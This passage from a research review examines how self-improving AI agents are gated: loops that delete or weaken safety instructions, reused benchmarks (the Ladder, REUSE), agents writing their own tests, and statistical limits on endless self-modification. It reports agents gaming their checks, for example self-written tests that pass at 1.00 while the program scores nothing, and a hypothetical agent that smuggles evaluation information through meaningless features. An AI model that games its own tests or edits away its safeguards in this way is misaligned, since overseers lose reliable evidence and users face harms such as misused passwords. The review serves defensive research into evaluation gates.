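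So and colleagues also confirmed the effect of batch size. When one essential safeguard lowered success by 15 points, the paired test kept all six agents protected with 20 tasks per batch but none with 40. The additional evidence, which would usually improve a gate, made this one better at detecting the benefit of removing the safeguard but left the harm undetected.

### Keeping the safeguards

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one freezes the safety text and lets the loop edit everything else. They tried this in four loops where a language model could otherwise rewrite the instructions freely. All four kept their safeguards and had the highest task success of any group of such loops. The weaker model misused passwords in about 2 percent of runs. However, one loop added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks. The designer also has to know in advance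 which text matters for safety.

The other remedy is to test the margin directly. Before accepting an edit, the gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that the agent is still protected without it. None of the six password loops with this gate lost protection, and misuse with the weaker model fell to 4 percent. Each removal requires 30 extra runs. In the file-clearing environment, the gate kept three safeguards and reduced task success by 35 points, while freezing only the essential safeguard reduced it by just 5. The margin test can also miss an edit that weakens a safeguard without deleting it, which happened in all three loops where a model rewrote the text freely.

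The experiments do not show how often self-editing agents lose safeguards in practice, because they cover only two environments, with one kind of harm each, and most of the deletions were planted. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times without planting any deletions. It left every password rule unchanged, but in two of the runs it added an instruction to log in with the stored passwords whenever needed. DeepSeek still followed the rules and caused no harm. The weaker model misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these edited sets of instructions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original text. So and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the whole set of instructions whenever the model changes, even if the safety rules look intact.

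## Evidence that has lost its authority: reused benchmarks and self-written tests

Retesting an agent after every change usually means reusing the same tasks, because good test tasks take a lot of work to make. But each new candidate builds on earlier ones that scored well on those tasks. The evaluation set is therefore less independent of the fiftieth candidate than it was of the first, and its scores gradually become weaker evidence.

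### How a score can rise without any learning

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how reusing a benchmark can inflate scores in machine learning competitions, where teams predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard displays their scores. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels. A contestant who knows nothing submits 400 lists of random answers and discards those that score below half. The 200 or so that remain average about 50.6 percent, by luck. The contestant then takes a majority vote among them on every label. The combined list scores about 57 percent on the leaderboard, but it would still score about 50 percent on fresh labels.

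Each score gives a little information about the hidden labels, and the vote combines it. For k submissions and n labels, the false gain grows roughly as √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. A self-editing loop can inflate its score the same way by accident, because it keeps the edits that scored well and builds on them.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. If a submission beats the team's best score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old best. With a one-point step, a team whose best score is 80 percent still sees 80 if it submits an 80.6, but sees 82 if it submits an 81.7.

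Small lucky gains then reveal almost nothing, and each published improvement makes the next lucky one less likely. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n labels, the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this limit by about 13 percent. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase in submissions would make the gain from the random-answer attack about ten times as large.

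They also describe a version that needs no chosen step size. It publishes a new score only if the gain over the previous best is larger than one standard error, which is roughly a significance test at the 15 percent level. To see whether this would hurt honest teams, they replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on the website Kaggle. A few teams in the top ten swapped places, but the differences from the original ranking were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

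A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs ten agents against one evaluation set, each with its own Ladder, could have the same problem if the agents share what they learn.

### REUSE: counting what the agent could have learned

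The Ladder keeps the displayed score close to the truth, but it does not limit the chance of a false promotion. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a gate called REUSE that does. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the whole run is a true improvement. Sun and colleagues name three sources of false promotions:

- Selection within a round: the best of several candidates probably owes some of its score to luck.
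- Repeated testing: more rounds give chance more opportunities.
- Adaptive dependence: earlier results on the evaluation set have shaped the later candidates.

The first two would occur even if every round used fresh tasks, and dividing an error budget among the statistical tests is enough to control them. The third comes from reusing tasks, and an ordinary statistical test does not account for it.

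REUSE reports to the agent only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any, and withholds all scores from the evaluation set. The agent can still use separate development data freely. Limiting the feedback in this way makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned from the evaluation set.

Suppose the agent proposes eight candidates per round and has reached round 10 with two promotions. The promotions could have come in any two of the nine earlier rounds (36 possibilities), and each could have gone to any of eight candidates (64 possibilities), so there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories. Each history determines the current incumbent and the next eight candidates without any further look at the evaluation set, so 18,432 comparisons could arise at this point. Each comparison is a fair test by itself. If the gate keeps the total chance of error across all of them small,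 the chance of error stays small whichever history occurs.

In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

αw(t)v(p) / [C(t − 1, p) K^(p+1)].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds. The weights w(t) = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] spread the budget over rounds and numbers of promotions. With α = 0.05, the allowance in the example is

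0.05 × (1/110) × (1/12) / 18,432,

or about 2 in a billion. REUSE spends half of this on the promotion test and half on estimating the smallest gain that the evidence supports. A candidate with no losses would need 30 wins to pass, compared with eight under PACE.

The count stays manageable because each round has only nine possible outcomes. If the gate instead returned all eight scores on 2,000 tasks, a single round could have more than 10^26.

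### How large a gain REUSE can detect

Let δ be the error allowance, n the number of tasks, and d the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d ln(2/δ) / n).

If the two versions disagree on 10 percent of tasks, the gain in the example must be at least 4.5 percentage points with 2,000 tasks, or 2 points with 10,000.

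Using fresh tasks in every round would avoid adaptive dependence, but each of the ten rounds would get only 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks. Even with a much more generous allowance of 0.05/80 per comparison, the smallest detectable gain would be about 4 points. Reusing all the tasks under the stricter rule is therefore better here.

The rule has to be strict because even yes-or-no answers can leak information. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that attaches a meaningless feature to each of its real improvements. If the gate promotes the candidate, the feature probably happens to suit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the agent combines the features from the promoted candidates into a final candidate that scores well but brings no real gain. They prove that, for one broad class of gates, this trick eventually works unless the required evidence grows with the number of promotions about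 as fast as it does in REUSE.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from measurements such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. Each method ran 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. The researchers estimated the true gain from every promotion on another 50,000 examples that no method could use, and counted a promotion as false if the estimated gain was zero or less.

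"Best score" in the table promotes the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set, however small. The next four methods use the same rule but search the way existing self-improving systems do. "SICA-style" also shows the language model up to ten of the highest-scoring earlier versions, while the other three choose which earlier version to edit. "PACE-style" applies an ordinary paired test at the 5 percent level, and "Bonferroni-style" divides the 5 percent equally among all 1,600 possible tests. False promotions are totals over 30 runs, and gains are in percentage points.

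| Method | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 | 6.36 | 62 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 | 3.89 | 18 | 4.03 |
| Elite | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 | 6.46 | 44 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
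| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, the Bonferroni-style rule and REUSE both avoided false promotions, but REUSE gained three times as much, probably because it tested far fewer candidates and chose them more carefully.

REUSE collected changes in a draft, checked them on 20,000 development examples and submitted a draft to the evaluation set only about four times per run. The few drafts it submitted were therefore large improvements, and those it promoted gained about 2.2 points on average. The Bonferroni-style rule instead tested every small edit separately. If versions disagree on 10 percent of examples, an edit must gain about 2.8 points to pass, which few do.

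Because REUSE tested so rarely, it also had more of its error budget for each test. The allowance counts only the rounds in which REUSE uses the evaluation set, and with one draft per test, K is 1. The first promotion test had an allowance of about 6 in 1,000, and the fourth was no stricter than the Bonferroni-style rule's 3 in 100,000. The 2 in a billion calculated above applies to a tenth round of testing with eight candidates in each round.

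Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round. With 2,000 examples, it made only 1.0 promotion per run, compared with 1.3 for the Bonferroni-style rule and 3.2 for the main version. They did not try the Bonferroni-style rule with REUSE's drafting and screening, so that rule might have done as well as REUSE. Either way, a designer with a strict gate should combine small edits and test them together.

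### When false promotions do little harm

The best-score rule had no statistical protection. About 19 percent of its promotions were false, yet its final gain was 0.02 points higher than REUSE's, a difference well within the margin of error. Its worst promotion lowered the score by only 0.89 points, and later promotions made up for such losses. It also promoted about 13 candidates per run, so it collected many small gains that a strict test would have missed.

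In the break-even rule, the harm H was small compared with the gain G, so the number of false promotions is a poor measure of damage. Some of the 75 promotions counted as false may not have been, because the estimate from 50,000 examples is typically off by about 0.1 points when two versions disagree on 5 percent of them.

The errors did little harm because nobody used the intermediate versions, the program could undo a bad change in a later round, and only accuracy mattered. These conditions do not hold for an agent that serves customers while it changes, or for one whose edits can remove safeguards.

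Unlike the best-score rule, REUSE can also give its user a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. This minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000, and it was below the estimated true gain in all 60 runs. A company that has to prove its progress to a customer or regulator might choose REUSE for this guarantee even if the final program is no better.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

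The experiment provides little evidence that adaptive dependence caused errors. The Bonferroni-style rule does not correct for this dependence and still made no false promotions. After 200 rounds with the best-score rule, the reused set of 2,000 examples overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had AI research agents develop models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. One group of agents saw full validation scores, while another was told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. The second group did as well or better.

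They then summarised each successful strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can specify a type of model and a few settings, but it can't describe many quirks of a particular set of examples. If good strategies are usually this simple, reuse will often do less harm than the worst case suggests.

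The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on held-out data. New agents working from short prompts could not reproduce these false gains. Used as a test, this attempt at reproduction flagged every checkpoint that had exploited the validation data and 9 percent of those that had not. A developer who suspects that reuse has made an evaluation set unreliable could try the same check before paying for a new one.

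### Fresh tasks with the same shortcut

Held-out tasks can expose changes that help only on familiar tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving a harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the chosen harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The paper concludes that the changes were probably shortcuts for particular tasks, although 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of a few points.

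*Bad Genius* (2026) examines shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. If the answer to every question in a benchmark happens to be in the newest file, a harness that always opens the newest file will also succeed on held-out questions, but it may fail in an office where the answers are in older files. The paper therefore recommends keeping the held-out tasks but changing how the test presents them. If much of the gain disappears, the harness was relying on the benchmark's format.

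REUSE cannot detect such shortcuts either. Its guarantee covers tasks drawn from the same source as the evaluation set, so the designer still has to make sure this source resembles real use.

### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them either by improving or by making the tests easier. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a set of tests for that program. Over ten rounds, each model rewrote both the program and the tests, which produced a score from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues separately measured how well the program played under hidden conditions, such as a controller that sometimes repeated the last action.

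Across five games and seven models, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on its own tests but earned no points in the hidden games, where random play earns 68.

Some models never found a useful strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one series of edits on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its test results stayed close to perfect. This can happen without cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into both its program and its tests.

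Guo and colleagues give a formula for the limits of such evidence. Let a be the share of sound candidates that a gate wrongly rejects and b the share of harmful ones that it wrongly accepts. Then

a + b ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how differently the available evidence behaves for sound and harmful candidates, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a perfect distinction. If TV is 0.2, a gate that rejects only 10 percent of sound candidates must accept at least 70 percent of harmful ones. A more careful judge cannot get around this limit without different evidence.

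### A hidden audit

Guo and colleagues' own gate, SEAL, lets the agent use its tests to find faults but not to make the final decision on a change. Instead, a fixed program compares the candidate with the incumbent on hidden games. If the candidate does clearly worse, SEAL restores the previous program and tests and tells the agent only that the change was rejected.

The table shows average Breakout scores over three runs. Random play earns 1.7 points and a human about 30. "Stricter tests only" forbids the agent from weakening its tests. "Own tests" rejects candidates that fail the agent's tests and restores the earlier version.

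| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

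SEAL had the highest average with every model, tying once with the version that revealed its scores. Forbidding weaker tests did not help reliably, because a test can become stricter and still measure the wrong thing. Scores varied widely between runs, especially for Doubao, so the exact differences are uncertain.

In a smaller comparison, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each gate. The average was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement here came from rejecting candidates and restoring the old version, and the hidden audit added relatively little. So although passing the agent's own tests proves very little, the tests may still be useful for blocking changes.

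The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its true score had dropped from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the true score stayed at 13.8. SEAL also allows a small loss with each accepted candidate and compares candidates only with the current version, so losses could add up, as they do in bio-creep.

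### When a source should decide

These results suggest several conditions that a source of evidence should meet before it can promote a candidate:

- The tasks resemble real use, including the format and the surrounding conditions. A designer can check this by changing the format and seeing whether the gain survives.
- The agent cannot write, choose or read the tasks, and cannot change the pass mark. SEAL's audit meets this condition, while a self-written test fails it.
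- The designer draws the evaluation set before the search begins and limits what each result reveals. The gate then allows for what it has revealed, as REUSE does, or the designer replaces the set.
- The results would look different if the candidate were harmful. The designer can check this by planting some harmful candidates and counting how many the source detects.
- The promotion covers only the uses that the test examined.

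The last condition matters because an agent may reuse a successful change far from where it was tested. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from permission to act on it. For example, an assistant may keep a note that a customer once approved a payment, but the note does not authorise the next payment, even if using it gave good results in one task.

Designers should apply these conditions more strictly when a mistake would do more harm. The best-score rule failed the third condition and still produced a good forest-cover program. A source that fails some of the conditions can also be used to suggest candidates, find faults or block a change that looks harmful. If it blocks a good change, the incumbent stays in place and the agent can resubmit the change with better evidence.

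## An endless series of changes: total risk and the cost of caution

An agent that can keep proposing changes and resubmitting those a gate has blocked may go through any number of tests. If each test has the same chance of a false promotion, a long enough series is almost certain to include one. Several researchers have asked whether a system can keep improving indefinitely while the total probability of a false promotion stays below a fixed limit.

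### Change only on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, avoids the problem by requiring a proof. The program can rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is more useful than carrying on as before. Carrying on includes searching for further proofs, so the comparison accounts for better changes the machine might find later.

The machine can handle uncertainty because its formal description of the world may include probabilities. According to Wu and colleagues, it is hard in practice to obtain such a description, and then a proof, for changes to a complex learning system. An engineer who lowers a classifier's learning rate can measure the effect but can seldom prove in advance that the change will help.

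The Statistical Gödel Machine, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses a statistical test instead of a proof. It also solves an easier problem, because it compares the candidate with the incumbent on one chosen measure and does not account for how the change might affect later searches.

### Dividing one error budget among endless tests

The procedure has five steps:

1. The system proposes changes and screens them on development data.
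2. It freezes the candidate and the incumbent, and fixes the score, the sampling method and the test.
3. It numbers the attempt and sets aside a share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh evidence and promotes the candidate only if it passes.
5. It counts the share as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test crashed, and continues from whichever version is now in place.

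If the total budget is δ, attempt k receives

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first attempt has a significance level of 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the thousandth about 1 in 20 million. The levels never reach zero, yet their sum never exceeds δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The first three levels, for example, add up to δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4)] = δ × 3/4, and the first K add up to δ × K/(K + 1).

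This controls the total risk because a false promotion can occur at attempt k only if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and such a candidate passes with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier. The probability of a false promotion at attempt k is therefore at most αₖ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The αₖ sum to at most δ, so the probability of any false promotion over an endless series is also at most δ.

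The attempts need not be independent, and the agent may use every earlier result to design its next candidate. But each test must be valid given that history, and the agent must not be able to alter the gate, the test data or the record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. If the measure of performance also stays the same and the system changes only through the gate, the probability that its performance ever falls is at most δ. The proof does not guarantee that any candidate will pass.

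The guarantee covers only the object the gate tested. A test of one trained network on new images does not show whether the same training recipe would work again with a different random start. To adopt the recipe itself, the designer would have to compare repeated training runs.

### What a later test costs

Later attempts need more evidence because their significance levels are lower. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to detect a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β, when the score on each task lies between 0 and 1:

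n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a gain of 0.02 (two percentage points of accuracy), 2/μ² is 5,000. The first square root is 1.92 at attempt 1 and 4.10 at attempt 1,000, and the second is 1.27 with 80 percent power. The gate therefore needs about 51,000 paired observations at attempt 1 and 144,000 at attempt 1,000.

Dividing the budget differently can make early tests stricter and late tests looser, or the reverse. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses δ/[3.39 k ln²(k + 1)], which eventually shrinks more slowly. With 2 in place of 3.39, the total would be 1.69 times the budget. The table compares the two schedules for δ = 0.05, a gain of 0.02 and 80 percent power.

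| Attempt | Level, Wu and colleagues | Observations | Level, Sengupta | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 | 0.031 | 49,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 0.00026 | 86,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 0.000007 | 111,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 144,000 | 0.0000003 | 132,000 |

A designer who knows that there will be exactly 1,000 attempts can give each one δ/1,000. Every test then needs about 97,000 observations, roughly a quarter fewer than the average under Wu and colleagues' schedule, which has to allow for a series of unknown length.

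The formula is conservative because it allows for the two versions giving opposite results on every task. If they disagree on only 10 percent of tasks, a paired test can detect the same gain with about 2,000 observations at the first attempt and 9,500 at the thousandth.

In either case, the number of observations needed usually depends more on the size of the gain than on how many attempts came before. By the formula, going from the first attempt to the thousandth multiplies that number by 2.8, while halving the gain multiplies it by four. Even the millionth attempt would need only about 231,000 observations to detect a gain of 0.02.

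### The controlled runs

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on the numerical integration task from the first section. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into 8 to 64 intervals. It starts with 16 intervals, and each of 40 rounds proposes a finer or coarser division. Screening uses eight comparisons, and a proposed division that looks better goes on to a confirmation test with up to 1,024 more. The gate could also run without a shared budget, with each confirmation test at the 5 percent level.

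The table gives averages over 2,000 runs for each of two tolerances, the largest error at which an estimate counts as correct.

| Tolerance | Gate | Runs with a false promotion | Curves solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5 percent tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
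| 0.001 | Refuse everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate 5 percent tests | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shared budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Refuse everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, confirmation prevented the harmful promotions that screening alone allowed, but the shared budget did no better than separate tests and required 8 percent more work. At the stricter tolerance, confirmation did not help, probably because a finer division solved every curve that a coarser one did, so a worse candidate could never look better.

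A second set of simulations used artificial candidates. In the basic version, 25 percent of them produced a strong gain, 20 percent a weak gain of 0.05, 30 percent no change and 25 percent a loss of 0.10. Each confirmation test used at most 512 observations. The final score is the sum of the true gains and losses from the candidates the gate accepted.

| Strong gain | Gate | Runs with a false promotion | Runs with a harmful one | Good promotions per run | Final score | Comparisons per run |
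|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Separate 5 percent tests | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.36 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0% | 5.03 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | Separate 5 percent tests | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.30 | 0.12 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 6,737 |

The results followed the same pattern in two further settings, where past success made later strong gains more likely. Across all four settings, the separate tests led to at least one false promotion in 303 of 8,000 runs. Only three of those runs included a harmful promotion, and in the other 300, every false promotion was a change with no effect. With the shared budget, false promotions occurred in 13 runs, and none were harmful.

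When strong gains were only 0.10, the shared budget reduced the final score by about three quarters and prevented one harmful promotion in 2,000 runs. By the break-even rule, this would be worthwhile only if a harmful promotion lowered the score by about 180 points, as much as 1,800 strong gains would raise it. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single harmful event, but the imbalance is so large that separate tests were clearly the better choice here.

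Small gains failed because of the test as well as the budget. The gate tested candidates by betting, with a stake that suits only gains above about 0.10. Wu and colleagues calculated how well any test could do with 512 observations. For a gain of 0.10, the best possible power was 73 percent at the 5 percent level, 15 percent at the tenth attempt and 4 percent at the fortieth. The gate's actual power was 29, 5 and 1 percent. A better test would have detected more small gains, but the limit of 512 observations would still have blocked most of them in the later rounds.

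### When the evidence per test stays fixed

Suppose each attempt can use only ten observations, each a win or a loss. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. The sixth attempt has an allowance of 1 in 840, so ten straight wins are enough to pass. The seventh has an allowance of 1 in 1,120, so from then on ten straight wins are not enough.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a set of results is if the candidate is better than if it is not. If this ratio can never exceed C, a good candidate passes attempt k with probability at most Cαₖ. The expected number of promotions over an endless series is then at most Cδ, so promotions eventually stop. With ten observations, C is 1,024 and this bound is about 51 promotions. With 512 observations, the bound has more than 150 digits, which is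 too large to matter in practice, though in theory promotions still stop.

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about a gate meant to accept safe changes and reject unsafe ones. At step n, let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. For a system to keep improving safely forever, the sum of all the fₙ should be finite and the sum of all the tₙ should be infinite.

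The two are linked by an inequality,

tₙ ≤ C × fₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and both constants depend on how much safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the gate can observe. If they overlap everywhere, any set of observations that the gate accepts will include some unsafe changes. To accept fewer of those, the gate must also accept fewer safe ones.

Suppose the gate receives one number for each change, and the numbers for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The inequality then holds with C = 2.7 and β = 2/3, so making fₙ a thousand times smaller makes the limit on tₙ a hundred times smaller. If fₙ follows Wu and colleagues' schedule with δ = 0.05, the limits on tₙ add up to less than 1.4, so even if every change were safe, the gate would accept fewer than two on average in an endless run.

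Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is standard and that its application to an endless series is the new part. The impossibility proof covers schedules that shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, but not slower ones such as 1/(n ln² n), the kind Sengupta uses. With these slower schedules, the best possible gate may be able to meet both conditions.

A second result limits how many safe changes any schedule can accept over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the budget allows one expected false acceptance over a million steps, even if every proposed change is unsafe. The best policy is to spread this budget evenly, which gives each step a false acceptance rate of one in a million. With the two bell curves, the best possible test at that rate accepts a safe change with probability 0.0000872. Over a million steps, it would accept at most about 87 changes on average, even if every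 change were safe. With the same budget, the limit is 9 for 100 steps and 33 for 10,000.

### Buying more separation

These limits assume that the distance between the two bell curves stays fixed. That assumption is reasonable if the gate checks the same few features of each change, because checking them again adds no information. But if the gate can run many fresh tests and average the results, the distance in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of tests.

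With 32 times as much independent evidence on each change, the curves are 5.7 standard deviations apart instead of one. At the same false acceptance rate of one in a million, the gate accepts about 82 percent of safe changes. It could accept more than 800,000 in a million steps, compared with 87. The tests use 32 times as much evidence in total, but the evidence used per accepted change falls from about 11,500 units to about 40.

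The same approach works for an endless series. If the evidence per test grows in proportion to the logarithm of the attempt number, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, power can stay at 80 percent while the total risk stays below δ. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold, as long as good candidates large enough to detect keep arriving. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes a fixed limit on how much the gate's evidence can differ between the two kinds of change. It rules out endless improvement for a gate whose evidence about each change never gets better.

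More tests help only if they can reveal the harm. If an unsafe change causes a fault in one use out of 100,000, a gate would need about 1.4 million trials to reduce its chance of missing the fault to one in a million. If the fault appears only in conditions that the tests never reproduce, no number of trials will distinguish the safe changes from the unsafe ones.

Scrivens also lists cases the theorems do not cover, including short series of about 100 steps or fewer, where a modest limit may be enough, and changes drawn from a discrete set. Edits to written instructions are discrete, so the results do not apply directly to most of the agents described earlier, although their gates may well fail to distinguish safe edits from unsafe ones too.

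### The escape by proof

Scrivens proposes replacing the statistical gate with a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose engineers have checked a robot's control program on a list of routes and found that it always stays at least two metres from any obstacle. They also know that changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most four metres. Any change smaller than half a unit is then safe on those routes. The general rule is to accept a change if its size is less than

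r = m/L,

where m is the margin of safety and L is the largest effect that one unit of change can have. This gate never accepts an unsafe change, and it still accepts some safe ones.

Scrivens presents this as a fundamental difference between classifying and verifying, but a simpler explanation is that the verifier has better information. Once the gate has a radius within which every change is safe, safe and unsafe changes no longer overlap everywhere, so the inequality does not apply. A classifier with the same measurement could use it the same way.

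It is hard to find a value of L that is certain to be large enough. Scrivens tested changes to 147,456 settings added to GPT-2, a small language model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the chosen radius were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35 percent of safe changes. But 50 successes alone cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 6 percent, so the guarantee depends on L being large enough.

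Scrivens estimated L from sample measurements as 0.168, including a fivefold safety factor. With a margin of 16.3, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but the test capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the trained settings. Eight of 100 changes outside the smaller radius failed, all at more than 1.5 times that radius. If any of the eight was within 97, the estimate of L was too low to support a proof. Scrivens does report proven values for systems with up to 17,408 settings, but treats a practical proof for large language models as an open problem.

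Proven limits for language models also tend to be very tight. Scrivens calculates that a model the size of GPT-2 can take about 3.5 training steps within the safe region around it, and a model with 7 billion parameters can take about 2.3. To go further, the system needs a new verified centre, and checking one may require exhaustive simulation or a new formal proof.

Scrivens estimates that a verifier could accept about 500,000 changes in a million steps, but this weakens as a comparison between the two gates because it counts accepted changes rather than progress. A system could keep accepting safe changes near its starting point indefinitely without improving much. The guarantee also covers only the listed routes and the chosen definition of safety. If safety is defined as low perplexity, for example, a language model could meet the definition and still give dangerous advice.

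### A limit on what the agent can become

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can also enlarge the family of models they choose from. For example, an agent might sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and raise its degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even random ones. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials up to a given degree, the VC dimension is that degree plus one.

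By the main theorem, an agent can learn from a limited sample with a guarantee that holds for any source of data if and only if the VC dimension of all the models it could ever reach, taken together, is bounded. If the agent can keep raising the degree, no sample is large enough for such a guarantee, even if each increase looked like an improvement.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose two gates, and a change must pass both:

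- **Validation:** the error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new models must belong to a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε bounds the gap between validation error and true error, with high probability, for every model in the family at once. In the worst case, validation error understates the new model's true error by ε and overstates the old model's by ε. Even then, the true error falls by at least τ.

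Because this limit covers the whole family, the agent can reuse one validation set for any number of attempts without a spending schedule. Without the capacity cap, no finite validation set would give a useful ε. Wu and colleagues' gate does not need the cap to avoid false promotions, because it tests each frozen candidate, however complex, on fresh evidence. But without the cap, it could reject an endless series of overfitted candidates.

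Reusing the validation set requires a wide margin. The limit ε is roughly proportional to √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n], where n is the size of the validation set and δ is the probability that the limit fails. If the constant is 1, K is 50, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, then ε is about 7 percentage points, and a change would have to lower the measured error by about 15 points plus τ. With a million examples, it would need about 1.5 points plus τ. For a family with a VC dimension in the millions, the rule would block every change unless the validation set were enormous. The paper acknowledges that large neural networks often learn well despite their flexibility, but a guarantee that covers every possible data source cannot rely on that.

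There is also a limit on how many changes can pass. If each one lowers the true error by at least τ, their number is at most

(starting error − lowest possible error)/τ.

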